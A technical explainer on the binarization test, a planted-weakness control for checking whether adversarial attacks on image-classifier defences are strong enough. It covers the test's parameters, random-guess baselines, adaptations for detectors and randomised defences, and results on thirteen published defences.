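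Suppose training gives a readout whose score is $x_1 + x_2$. The planted corner scores 2, and the highest-scoring inner sample, $(0.9, 0.8)$, scores 1.7. The classifier $h$ puts an input in class 1 if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, so any $t$ between 1.7 and 2 separates the planted corner from the inner samples. Placing the threshold halfway between the two scores gives $t = 1.85$, and placing it nine tenths of the way from 1.7 to 2 gives $t = 1.97$.

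The adversarial inputs form a small triangle in the corner of the square. Its two short sides have length $2 - t$ and the whole square has area 4, so a uniform random guess falls in the triangle with probability

$$p = \frac{(2 - t)^2}{8}.$$

For $t = 1.85$, $p$ is about 0.28%. The chance that at least one of 200 guesses succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^{200}$, or about 43%. For $t = 1.97$, $p$ drops to about 0.011% and the chance to about 2%.

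A gradient attack succeeds much more easily. The gradient of the score is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so one sign-gradient step of full size moves the input from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which is adversarial for either threshold. But an attack that receives zero gradients stays at $(0, 0)$ however many steps it takes. An attack that stops too soon also fails. Three steps of size 0.25 end at $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the score is 1.5, and a fourth step would have reached $(1, 1)$.

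| Threshold | Position between inner sample and corner | 200 random guesses | One full sign-gradient step | Any number of steps with zero gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1.7 | At the inner sample | About 90% | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1.85 | Halfway | About 43% | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1.97 | Nine tenths | About 2% | Succeeds | Fails |

Guessing works nine times out of ten at the lowest threshold, so we learn little about an attack from its success there. An attack that succeeds at the highest threshold has almost certainly used information about the classifier.

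The ε-ball of a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners instead of the toy's four, so a random guess has essentially no chance of hitting the planted corner. Random guesses succeed on real controls only when $h$ also puts other parts of the ball in class 1.

### Why the test keeps the feature extractor

On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues explain that they reuse the feature extractor so that the altered classifier stays as close as possible to the original. The reason why this preserves most obstacles to a gradient attack is visible in the chain rule. Write the new classifier's score as $s(x) = w \cdot f^*(x) + b$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Then

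$$\nabla_x s(x) = J(x)^\top w.$$

The original logits are also linear in the features. Logit $k$, with weights $w_k$, has the gradient $J(x)^\top w_k$. Every gradient in either classifier is therefore $J(x)^\top$ times some vector. If a rounding step inside the extractor makes $J(x)$ zero, the attack gets zero gradients from both classifiers. If an erratic activation function such as k-winners-take-all makes $J(x)$ jump from one image to the next, the gradients of both will usually jump too. Random noise inside the extractor also affects both.

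Attacks that use no gradients are also tested against the same extractor. For instance, a transfer attack that searches on a substitute for the defence has to produce images that work on the real $f^*$. An attack whose code omits part of the extractor will tend to do badly on $h$ for the same reason that it does badly on the defence.

Replacing the readout removes whatever robustness the original classifier had against the planted change. Suppose the extractor in the toy example multiplied both values by 0.001. An original classifier that needed a change of 0.5 in the features before switching labels would then be perfectly robust, because the attacker can move each feature by only 0.001. But training can give the new readout weights 1,000 times as large, which makes the planted corner adversarial again. A linear readout can separate the planted image from the inner points however small the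 difference between their features under $f^*$, provided the planted image's features are not a weighted average of the inner points' features. The test can therefore produce a vulnerable control from a robust defence as well as from a vulnerable one.

In step 6, Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new readout so that its logits have the same range as the original classifier's. Some attacks fail only because the logits are very large or very small, as PGD with the cross-entropy loss does on extremely confident models. The size of the logits depends partly on the readout's weights, so keeping the extractor may not preserve this obstacle. If the defended classifier had huge logits and the new readout had modest ones, PGD would pass the control and then fail on the defence. The rescaling matches only the range of the logits, so the control can still lack obstacles that depend on other properties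 of the original readout.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the developers' own evaluation code for each defence, changing only what was necessary to insert the test. Rewriting the attack from scratch would have removed some of the faults in settings and code that the control is supposed to expose.

### What makes a control harder or easier

A control's difficulty can vary because step 5 requires only that the readout separate the sampled points. Many readouts do this but classify the rest of the ε-ball differently. Zimmermann and colleagues describe several choices that determine how much of the ball falls in class 1.

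More inner points make the control harder. $g$ must output 0 at each one, which limits how much of the surrounding region the readout can put in class 1. In the toy example, a larger sample would probably contain a point with a score above 1.7. If the highest inner score were 1.85, the halfway threshold would rise from 1.85 to 1.925, and the success rate of 200 random guesses would drop from 43% to about 13%.

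A rough calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose the weights of the readout were fixed in advance, and the threshold sat just above the highest score among $N_i$ random inner samples. Now draw $m$ more points from the same region. Each of the $N_i + m$ points is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that at least one new point beats the threshold is

$$\frac{m}{N_i + m}.$$

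For 200 guesses, the formula gives about 17% with 999 inner samples and about 2% with 9,999. The true rate is probably higher, because training fits the weights to those particular samples, which makes new points more likely to cross the threshold.

Planting more points makes the control easier, sometimes drastically, because the attack has more targets. Suppose the evaluator plants $(1, -1)$ in the toy example as well as $(1, 1)$, and no inner sample has a first value above 0.9. A readout that uses only $x_1$, with a threshold of 0.95, separates both corners from the inner samples. Class 1 is now a strip along one whole side of the square and covers 2.5% of it, so the chance that at least one of 200 random guesses lands in it is more than 99%.

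The number $\xi$ sets the gap between the inner and boundary points. A smaller $\xi$ keeps the inner points closer to the clean image, which makes the two groups easier to separate. It also leaves a thicker outer layer of the ball in which no sample forces $h$ to output 0, so it probably makes adversarial examples easier for the attack to find.

The position of the decision boundary, meaning the surface where $h$ switches from class 0 to class 1, is the finest adjustment. After training, the evaluator can shift this surface by changing only the constant $b$ in the readout. Let $s_i$ be the highest score of any inner point and $s_b$ the score of the planted point, both computed without the constant. A parameter $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 then sets the threshold:

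$$t = s_i + \kappa\,(s_b - s_i).$$

The halfway threshold in the toy example corresponds to $\kappa = 0.5$ and the threshold of 1.97 to $\kappa = 0.9$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the region of adversarial inputs around the planted point shrinks towards nothing, but the planted point always stays inside it, so the guarantee holds at every setting.

The published descriptions of $\kappa$ contradict each other. In the appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues define it as the distance from the planted point to the decision boundary, divided by the distance from the planted point to the closest inner point. Taken literally, this means a large $\kappa$ puts the decision boundary right next to the inner points, which makes the test easy. But according to a figure caption in the main text, a larger $\kappa$ brings the boundary closer to the planted point, which makes the test hard. Their earlier workshop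 version gives only the ratio and doesn't state the direction. The formula above follows the caption, which also fits the other choices in the appendix, since several of them make the test harder.

### Random guessing as the yardstick

An evaluator cannot tell from these parameters alone how hard a control is for a particular defence, because difficulty also depends on the extractor. A setting that leaves a tiny adversarial region for one network may leave a large one for another. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by attacking each altered classifier with random guesses, which use no knowledge of the model, and computing the R-ASR.

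In principle, the random attack should get about as many guesses as the real attack makes queries to the model. For PGD with $N$ steps, that means $N$ random images. The experiments used 400 guesses, many more than an attack with 20 or 100 steps would require. Half of the guesses came from inside the ε-ball and half from its corners, where every colour value changes by the maximum amount. Including the corners raised the R-ASR considerably and gave a more realistic estimate of the difficulty.

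Guesses from the corners have practically no chance of hitting the planted corner. They probably help because the readout learns something more general than that corner's position. An inner sample changes the average pixel by roughly half the permitted amount, while any corner changes every pixel by the full amount. If some feature responds to the overall strength of the noise, the readout can use it to separate the planted point from the inner points, and then many other corners will also land in class 1. An attack could pass such a control by adding as much noise as the limit allows. Guesses from the corners would reveal this, whereas guesses from the inside alone would make the control look harder than it is.

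The R-ASR is a minimum standard for the attack. A low value shows that blind guessing doesn't work, but not that an attack needs good gradients, because a moderately clever search that uses only the model's outputs might do far better than guessing.

### The settings in the published experiments

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 randomly chosen images from the CIFAR-10 test set. For most defences they used the following values.

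| Setting | Usual value | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit ε ($\ell_\infty$ norm) | 8/255 | 0.01 for one defence |
| Inner samples per image, $N_i$ | 999 | 9,999 for one defence |
| Planted points per image, $N_b$ | 1 | 10 for one defence |
| Gap between inner and boundary points | 0.05ε | None |
| Position of the decision boundary, $\kappa$ | 0.999 | None |
| Random guesses for the R-ASR | 400 | None |

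The gap of 0.05ε corresponds to $\xi = 0.95$, so with ε = 8/255 an inner sample changes each colour value by less than 7.6 of the 255 steps. The test draws the inner samples uniformly and takes the planted point from the corners of the ball, because this makes the test harder than other boundary points would. The defence with 9,999 inner samples needed that many because its controls were too easy, and even then its R-ASR did not fall below 0.75.

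With the usual settings, the test computes features for 1,001 points per image: the clean image, 999 inner samples and one planted corner. For 512 images, the extractor runs just over half a million times before the attack begins. All the results in the paper took about 2,500 hours on a single graphics processor. A research group can manage that, though using ten times as many inner samples per image would take correspondingly more computing time.

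With 512 images, an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 487 of the altered classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues report no error bars, but ordinary sampling error can be estimated. For a true success rate of 0.95, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{512}} \approx 0.01.$$

Scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are thus hard to tell apart, although the first fails and the second passes. A score of 0.5 or 0.1 clearly fails.

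### How difficulty separates strong attacks from weak ones

Zimmermann and colleagues varied $\kappa$ to see how much the position of the decision boundary matters. They used a 2019 defence by Mustafa and co-workers that restricts how a network's hidden layers may represent images. Researchers already had three attacks against it. The weakest was the PGD attack from the original evaluation, and Auto-PGD was stronger. The strongest was FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack by Croce and Hein, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary.

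| Attack | Robust accuracy it measures on the real defence | Success rate on the controls as the decision boundary moves towards the planted point |
|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 32.32% | Falls |
| Auto-PGD | 8.16% | Falls |
| FAB | 0.71% | Stays at 1.0 |
| Random guessing | Not reported | Falls |

Since robust accuracy is an upper bound, FAB's result shows that PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 31.6% of the test images and Auto-PGD for at least 7.4%. FAB was the best attack both on the real defence and on the controls, where it kept finding an adversarial example every time while PGD and Auto-PGD got worse.

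FAB's success rate stayed constant while those of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, so an existing attack could still find the adversarial examples. PGD and Auto-PGD therefore declined because they are weak against this defence, not because the controls had become unreasonably hard. The experiment also shows why an evaluator can't choose $\kappa$ arbitrarily. When the decision boundary is far from the planted point, the weaker attacks succeed more often, which makes the difference between them and FAB harder to see.

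This is only one defence, however, and Zimmermann and colleagues already knew which attack was the strongest. Someone evaluating a new defence usually has no counterpart to FAB, only the attack they want to validate and the random attack. If their score falls as the controls get harder, they can't immediately tell whether the attack is weak or the control has become too demanding.

### Choosing the difficulty

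The test can produce both false passes and false failures. A false pass happens when the control is so easy that a useless attack succeeds. In the toy example with the threshold just above 1.7, PGD with zero gradients never leaves its starting point, so running it from 200 random starting points amounts to making 200 random guesses. At least one guess succeeds about 90% of the time. On controls like this, a completely broken attack would come close to the pass mark of 0.95, and with 400 starting points it would exceed it, at about 99%.

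If the control is too hard, an adequate attack fails it, which is a false alarm. Suppose an attack follows the gradient correctly but always stops slightly short, at $(0.98, 0.98)$. Its score is 1.96, which is enough for a threshold of 1.85 but not for 1.97. This imprecision might never matter on the real defence, because the adversarial examples there may fill a much larger part of the ball. The attack would then fail the hard control despite finding every adversarial example in the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues make the general point that finding an adversarial example can be harder in the modified defence than in the original.

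They regard a false pass as more dangerous than a false alarm, so their tuning procedure starts with a hard test. A false alarm makes the evaluator do extra work on an attack that was already good enough, but a false pass can lead to the publication of a worthless robustness claim.

The evaluator starts with the hardest possible configuration of the test. In the workshop version, Zimmermann and colleagues add that it should still be computationally feasible, since one can always make the test harder by adding more inner samples. The evaluator then lowers the difficulty in steps until the attack reaches a perfect or almost perfect score. If it never does, the attack has failed the test, and there is little reason to trust the robust accuracy it measured.

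An attack that does reach such a score has not passed yet. The evaluator still has to compare the score with the R-ASR at the same difficulty. Three invented results show how the comparison works:

- A test score of 0.98 with an R-ASR of 0.04 is a pass. The attack finds what guessing almost never finds.
- A test score of 0.98 with an R-ASR of 0.93 shows very little, because nearly any method would have succeeded.
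- A test score of 0.30 with an R-ASR of 0.35 is strong evidence of a poor attack, since it does no better than blind guessing.

The procedure needs this comparison because an evaluator who may keep lowering the difficulty can eventually get almost any attack to pass. A high R-ASR shows that the control has become too easy to count. But Zimmermann and colleagues require only that the attack's score be "substantially higher" than the R-ASR, without saying by how much. Whether 0.96 is high enough when random guessing scores 0.50 is therefore a matter of judgement. The person making that judgement often built the defence and also decides when to stop tuning, which can bias the result in the defence's favour.

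A report would be more informative if it gave the scores at several difficulties, as in the experiment with PGD, Auto-PGD and FAB. An attack that keeps scoring 1.0 while the R-ASR falls from 0.9 to almost zero is more convincing than one that scores 0.95 at a single setting. If the score falls with the R-ASR, much of the attack's success is probably due to the size of the target.

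## Adapting the test to detectors and unusual classifiers

The binarization test replaces a classifier's last linear layer. It must be adapted for defences that also reject inputs or that choose a class in some other way. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to three defences with detectors and two with unusual last layers, and advise developers of other defences to write their own tests.

### Why the attack must fool two components

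A detector inspects each input and rejects it if it looks manipulated. Write $r(x) = 1$ if the detector rejects an image and $r(x) = 0$ if it accepts it. To break the defence on an image $x_c$ with true label $y$, an attacker needs an image $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$d(x_c, x') \leq \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad r(x') = 0.$$

An attack that ignores the detector can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong but the detector rejects, even if a nearby image would fool both. Evaluators who count this as a failed attack may overestimate the detector's robustness.

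Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged in their control, because adjusting it could require a difficult optimisation of its own, and retrain only the classifier's readout. They do this once with planted images that the detector accepts (the regular test) and once with planted images that it rejects (the inverted test), and an adequate attack must pass both tests.

### The regular test

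The evaluator draws random points at distance ε from the clean image until the detector accepts one, then trains the readout to put that point in class 1. The planted point is a complete adversarial example, because the altered classifier $h$ mislabels it and the detector accepts it. If the detector accepts one boundary point in 20, the evaluator needs 20 draws on average.

Some attacks on detectors also need a guide image. A feature-matching attack takes an image of another class that the detector accepts, and alters the target image until its features resemble the guide's. On the real defence, a photograph from another class can serve as the guide. In the control, the two classes are mild and strong perturbations of the same picture, so the evaluator has to make guides for class 1. These reference samples lie outside the ε-ball:

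$$\mathcal{X}_r = \{\hat{x}''_1, \dots, \hat{x}''_{N_r}\} \ \text{ with } d(x_c, \hat{x}''_j) = \eta\epsilon, \quad \eta > 1.$$

The evaluator again redraws any reference samples that the detector rejects, labels the accepted ones 1 and includes them when training the readout. Zimmermann and colleagues used $\eta = 1.75$, which gives a distance of 14 colour steps when ε = 8/255. At that distance, the attack can't return a reference sample as its answer.

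Algorithm 2, their pseudocode for both tests, selects the wrong points. A detector output of 1 means rejection, but the algorithm keeps only the boundary and reference points with an output of 1. If implemented as written, the regular test would plant rejected images and then require accepted ones. The inverted test would do the opposite, and neither would guarantee that a solution exists. The main text gives the correct condition. The appendix also swaps two symbols, so that $\xi$ stands for the distance of the reference samples and $\eta$ for the gap between inner and boundary points.

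### The inverted test

Developers tune a detector for the original classification task, so it may reject hardly anything in the control. An attack that ignores the detector would then pass the regular test. Zimmermann and colleagues take this possibility seriously because many published evaluations of detectors used such attacks.

In the inverted test, the evaluator reverses the detector's output, so the attack must find an image that $h$ puts in class 1 and the detector rejects. The evaluator plants a boundary point that the detector rejects, then proceeds as before. The task only checks whether the attack can control the detector's response, and a real attacker would have no use for such an image.

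The invented two-dimensional example used earlier for the binarization test shows the difference if each image gets a third value, $x_3$. The feature extractor returns only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the readout's score is $x_1 + x_2$, and class 1 begins above 1.85. An attack that ignores the detector takes one full sign-gradient step from $(0, 0, 0)$. The third value doesn't affect the score, so it stays at 0, and the attack ends at $(1, 1, 0)$, which is in class 1. Whether the attack passes depends on the detector:

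| The detector rejects if | Planted in the regular test | Regular test | Planted in the inverted test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3 > 0.5$ | $(1, 1, -1)$ | Passes, because the detector accepts $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | Fails |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 > 1.5$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | Fails, because the detector rejects $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, -1)$ | Passes |

An attack that also used the detector's output would move $x_3$ up or down as required and pass in all four cases.

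The same logic gives a rough limit on the scores. Suppose an attack ignores the detector and always reaches class 1, and the detector rejects a share $q$ of its images. Its score is $1 - q$ in the regular test and $q$ in the inverted test, so the lower score is at most 0.5. The limit is rough because $q$ can differ between the tests, which have their own planted points and readouts. Zimmermann and colleagues measured scores of 0.26 and 0.63 for one such attack. They use the lower score for each attack in their summary of results.

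Repeating the attack can defeat this safeguard. If $q = 0.5$ and the attack runs five times from independent starting points, at least one result gets the required response with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, in each test. The attack then passes both tests without using the detector. The R-ASR may not reveal this, because random guesses must also reach class 1, which they may rarely do.

The inverted test also requires planting images that the detector rejects. Zimmermann and colleagues reason that a detector with any robustness must reject some adversarial examples. But their procedure samples random noise, and a detector might reject optimised perturbations while accepting all random ones. The evaluator would then never find a rejected image by random sampling, and would probably have to plant an optimised perturbation instead.

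### Ensembles of readouts and class prototypes

Two of the defences without detectors don't end in a single linear layer. One of them, Verma and Swami's 2019 defence, uses error-correcting output codes. Each class has a code word, several readouts predict parts of the code, and the classifier picks the class whose code word best matches the predictions. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced this ensemble with an ensemble of binary readouts. A single readout would have been simpler, but it would have removed the step that combines several outputs, and that step might hinder an attack. If the ensemble averages its readouts' scores, the guarantee still holds, because when every readout gives the planted image a positive score and the clean image a negative one, the averages have the same signs.

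The defence that Pang and co-workers proposed in "Rethinking softmax cross-entropy loss for adversarial robustness" (2020) assigns each class a fixed vector, its prototype. The network maps an image to a vector $z$ and picks the class with the nearest prototype. For the control, Zimmermann and colleagues kept two prototypes, $\mu_0$ for the inner points and $\mu_1$ for the boundary points, and retrained the linear layer that turns features into $z$. The altered classifier chooses class 1 if $z$ is closer to $\mu_1$, which means that the following difference is positive:

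$$\|z - \mu_0\|^2 - \|z - \mu_1\|^2 = 2\,z \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \|\mu_0\|^2 - \|\mu_1\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $z$, and $z$ is linear in the features, so the new layer can separate the planted image from the inner points whenever an ordinary linear readout could. But keeping the prototypes means the loss is still based on squared distances. Its gradients differ from those of a loss based on ordinary logits, so an attack designed for ordinary logits may still do badly.

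Zhang and colleagues adapted the test to a more complicated model, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which is randomised and has several readouts. They reduced the model to two output classes, always attacked from class 0 to class 1, and set the constant in the readout so that random search didn't trivially succeed. They don't describe how they retrained the separate readouts.

### A design rule for other defences

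Zimmermann and colleagues give no general recipe, but their adaptations suggest one:

1. Keep every component that could hinder the attack, including detectors, random noise and any step that combines several outputs.
2. Change only what guarantees the weakness.
3. Run the planted example through the complete altered defence and confirm that it meets every condition the attack has to meet.
4. Measure how often random guessing finds an adversarial example.

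In several kinds of defence, the component that hinders the attack is also the only place to put a weakness, so the first two instructions conflict. Zhang and colleagues' test seems to be the only planted control from 2023 to 2026 for a defence outside the standard form. There seem to be none for nearest-neighbour classifiers, generative classifiers or input purification, so the constructions suggested for them here are inferred from the rule and untested.

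### Nearest-neighbour and generative classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares an image's features with those of stored training images and assigns the class by a vote among the $k$ closest. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a version of their test conceivable for this kind of classifier. With $k = 1$, the evaluator could skip training and replace the stored images with the inner points, labelled 0, and the planted point, labelled 1. The planted image is at distance zero from its stored copy, so it is assigned to class 1 unless an inner point has identical features. With $k = 5$, three stored copies of the planted point would form a majority, though the evaluator should check that the clean image is still assigned to class 0.

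This construction keeps the selection of neighbours, which changes abruptly as the image changes and can therefore obstruct a gradient attack. A rough calculation suggests that random guessing would also rarely succeed against the control. It assumes that the classifier compares raw pixels, and it measures distance as the root-mean-square difference per colour value, in units of ε. A random image in the ε-ball lies about $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ from a typical inner point but about $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$ from the planted corner, so it almost never lands in class 1. An attack that moves straight from the clean image to the corner enters class 1 halfway, where the corner becomes closer than the clean image.

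The test is harder to adapt to generative classifiers, and Zimmermann and colleagues think it may be impossible. These classifiers use a separate model for each class to estimate how likely that class is to produce a given image, then choose the class with the highest likelihood. The class models do all the classifying and are also the likely obstacle to an attack, so retraining them to create a weakness could remove the obstacle. The evaluator could instead keep the models unchanged and train a linear readout on their log-likelihoods. For CIFAR-10, however, this provides only ten numbers per image, far fewer than the features of a typical network. The planted image's ten numbers would therefore more often be a weighted average of those of the inner points, and the evaluator would have to skip that image.

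When planting fails, an evaluator can look for adversarial examples that already exist. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) search a small slice of the ε-ball almost exhaustively. They restrict the search to between one and six directions, divide each into 9 to 1,001 steps and try every combination. They also try an equal number of random points in the slice and run PGD within it. Any image for which the grid search finds an adversarial example serves as a positive control for PGD, without any change to the model.

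| Model | Grid search | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

The percentages are shares of the images that at least one method broke. On the undefended network, PGD missed none of these images after ten starts. On k-winners-take-all, PGD still missed 9% after 20 starts, although those images had adversarial examples in a slice of at most six dimensions. The method requires a deterministic model, and it provides no control for a defence that has no adversarial examples in the slice.

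### Randomised defences

If a defence makes random choices, the planted example has to remain adversarial from one run to the next. Suppose the altered defence puts the planted image in class 1 with probability 0.9 on each run, and the evaluator checks each attack result once. An attack that always returned the planted image would score only about 0.9, below the pass mark of 0.95, so the test would wrongly judge the attack too weak.

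A low $c$ causes false passes. Lucas and colleagues point out that a classifier that is correct with probability $p$ on each independent run is correct on all $N$ runs with probability $p^N$. With $c = 0.98$, submitting the clean image 100 times yields class 1 at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The R-ASR would also be high in this case if the random attack gets as many attempts.

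The evaluator can reduce both errors by training the readout on many runs of each image and discarding planted points that don't reach, say, $s = 0.99$ on fresh runs. The attack's own results need the same check. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, the set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, originally accepted an image as adversarial after one wrong answer, so some of these images were adversarial only by luck. Running each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy reduced the measured robust accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

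Fixing the random seed makes the guarantee exact again, but the attack then no longer has to cope with changing noise. Lucas and colleagues' experiments indicate how much this can matter. They ran PGD on three randomised defences and on versions with fixed seeds:

- Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five copies.
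- A defence that refines a noisy image with an energy-based model gave almost identical results in both versions.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise.

An attack validated only on a fixed-seed control could therefore do considerably worse on the real DiffPure. Lucas and colleagues recommend evaluating a deterministic version alongside any randomised defence. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could build two controls, one with a fixed seed and one with fresh noise. If the attack failed with the fixed seed, that would point to a fault unrelated to changing noise. If it failed only with fresh noise, that would suggest it averages over too few draws.

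The original attack failed in 40% of cases. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their planted examples remained adversarial on fresh runs, so some of those failures may be due to the control. The original attack was still too weak, since Zhang's own attack broke far more images.

### Input purification

DiffPure, like other purification defences, cleans an image before classifying it. If $P$ is the purifier, the feature extractor in the binarization test becomes $f^*(P(x))$. A readout can separate the planted image from the inner points only if some difference between them survives purification, but the purifier is designed to remove small differences. One common attack relies on this. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the attack computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing, on the assumption that purified images stay close to the clean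 ones.

The evaluator may not notice that a randomised purifier has removed the difference between the planted image and the inner points. The standard test records one random purification of each image, and a readout with hundreds of weights can probably isolate the planted image by fitting the noise from that run. The readout then classifies every training point correctly, as the test requires. On the next run the noise is different, and the planted image is no more likely than an inner point to be assigned to class 1.

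The surviving difference must be large compared with this noise for the control to be reliable. Suppose the readout's scores vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, follow a normal distribution, and average $\Delta$ higher for the planted image than for an inner point. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies either image correctly with probability $\Phi(\Delta / 2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 99% requires a $\Delta$ of about $4.7\sigma$.

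If the planted image doesn't survive, the evaluator could weaken the purifier, for instance by adding less noise or using fewer steps. Enlarging ε for the control might also work. Either change makes the control easier to attack than the real defence. The evaluator could also plant a perturbation optimised to survive purification, but finding one already requires a fairly good attack, and the control would then be easier for attacks similar to that one.

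Such perturbations do seem to exist. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that gradient attacks act on the diffusion model itself and push its outputs towards adversarial images. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that diffusion models alter an image strongly, so adversarial noise has to survive those changes. Even so, 100 steps of PGD with averaged gradients lowered the paper's estimate of worst-case robust accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that were initially classified correctly.

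Weakening the purifier can also hide the main obstacles to attacking the real defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three: vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and large randomness. To save memory, DiffPure's developers computed gradients with the adjoint method, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that this method's accuracy depends on a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) instead uses the full gradient, storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, and averages over many random draws. A shortened purifier might fit in memory without such measures, so an attack could pass the control with exact gradients and fail on the real defence with approximate ones.

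The control also takes a lot of computation, because the test needs half a million images at its usual settings and the evaluator would have to purify each one, before repeating any with fresh noise. The attack adds to this, and the successful one in *Keep It Real* ran for two days on two A100 GPUs. An evaluator could reduce the computation by using fewer test images. With 64 instead of the usual 512, the standard error of a score near 0.95 rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03, which is still small enough to expose an attack that misses half of the planted examples.

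## What the test found in thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the binarization test to thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken eleven of them, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two during the study. All thirteen original evaluations had therefore overestimated robustness. Eleven of them failed the test, whereas all thirteen would have failed a perfect control.

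### Two attacks for each defence

For each defence, the study compared the developers' original attack, with their own code and settings, to an improved attack that had broken the defence. If the test works as intended, the original attack should score below the pass mark of 0.95 and the improved attack should reach it. For the three defences with detectors, the score is the lower of the scores from the regular and inverted tests. The whole study took 2,500 hours of computation, or roughly eight days per defence.

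Some of the improved attacks came from the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which covered a different set of thirteen defences. Zimmermann and colleagues describe all thirteen defences in their own study as peer-reviewed, but in their reference list they cite no conference or journal for two, adversarial interpolation and the teacher-guided curriculum.

| Defence | Method | Original attack | Improved attack | Robust accuracy, original and improved |
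|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018) | Encodes each colour value as a row of binary digits | Fails | Passes | Graph only |
| Feature scattering (2019) | Trains on images altered to disturb their features | Passes | Passes | Graph only |
| Restricted hidden space (2019) | Limits how hidden layers may represent images | Fails | Fails | 32.32%, 8.16% |
| Error-correcting output codes (2019) | Combines several readouts into a code word | Fails | Passes | Graph only |
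| The Odds Are Odd (2019) | Detector based on the classifier's confidence | Fails | Passes | Graph only |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Fails | Passes | Graph only |
| Mixup inference (2020) | Blends the input with other images | Fails | Fails | Graph only |
| EMPIR (2020) | Combines networks of different numerical precision | Passes | Passes | Graph only |
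| Class prototypes (2020) | Picks the class with the nearest fixed vector | Fails | Passes | Graph only |
| Adversarial interpolation (2020) | Trains on adversarially blended images | Fails | Fails | Graph only |
| Honeypots (2020) | Detector that relies on planted weaknesses | Fails | Fails | Graph only |
| ML-LOO (2020) | Detector based on how parts of an image affect the output | Fails (0.26) | Passes (0.99) | 99%, below 12% |
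| Teacher-guided curriculum (2021) | Trains a network with guidance from a teacher | Fails (0.04) | Passes (1.0) | 60.15%, at most 1% |

The pass and fail marks come from the workshop version, which prints them beside the graph. The paper gives most scores and robust accuracies only as points on a graph, but it states that every improved attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12%. The 8.16% figure for the restricted hidden space comes from Auto-PGD, which was probably the improved attack in that comparison.

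For seven defences, the original attack failed the test and the improved one passed. For four, both failed, and for two, both passed. The abstract reports that the original evaluations of eleven defences fail while the stronger attacks pass, but this is true of only seven. The improved attack scored higher than the original for every defence except EMPIR, where the original already had a perfect score.

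### Two defences that nobody had broken

When Zimmermann and colleagues began, no independent researcher had shown that the teacher-guided curriculum or ML-LOO was less robust than claimed. These two cases are therefore the most like reviewing a new defence with no better attack to compare with.

Sarkar and co-workers reported 60.15% robust accuracy for the teacher-guided curriculum, a training method meant to make a network rely on the right parts of an image. Their attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, finding an adversarial example for only about 20 of 512 altered classifiers, although all 512 had at least one.

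Zimmermann and colleagues then read the evaluation code and found that it didn't freeze the statistics of the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each activation $a$ with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer takes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them. Once training is over, it should use the stored averages and leave them alone. Otherwise the model changes while the attack is running.

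An invented example shows how this can hinder an attack. Suppose the stored mean is 2, and an attack raises an activation from 2 to 3 for every image in the batch. With the stored mean, the centred value $a - \mu$ rises from 0 to 1. If the layer uses the batch's own mean instead, $\mu$ also rises to 3 and the centred value stays at 0, cancelling the attack's progress. If the statistics keep updating, an image that fools the model at one step may also fail to fool it a few steps later.

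The researchers repaired the attack by freezing these layers and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy to at most 1%. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The original attack's low score gave them a reason to inspect the code but didn't show where the problem was.

ML-LOO, by Yang and co-workers, is a detector, but its developers' attack was designed only to fool the classifier. The attack scored 0.26 on the regular test, where the detector must accept the adversarial image, and 0.63 on the inverted test, where the detector must reject it. If the detector responded the same way in both tests, the attack reached class 1 in 89% of cases, the sum of the two scores. That would mean the attack was fairly good at fooling the classifier and failed the regular test mostly because it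 ignored the detector.

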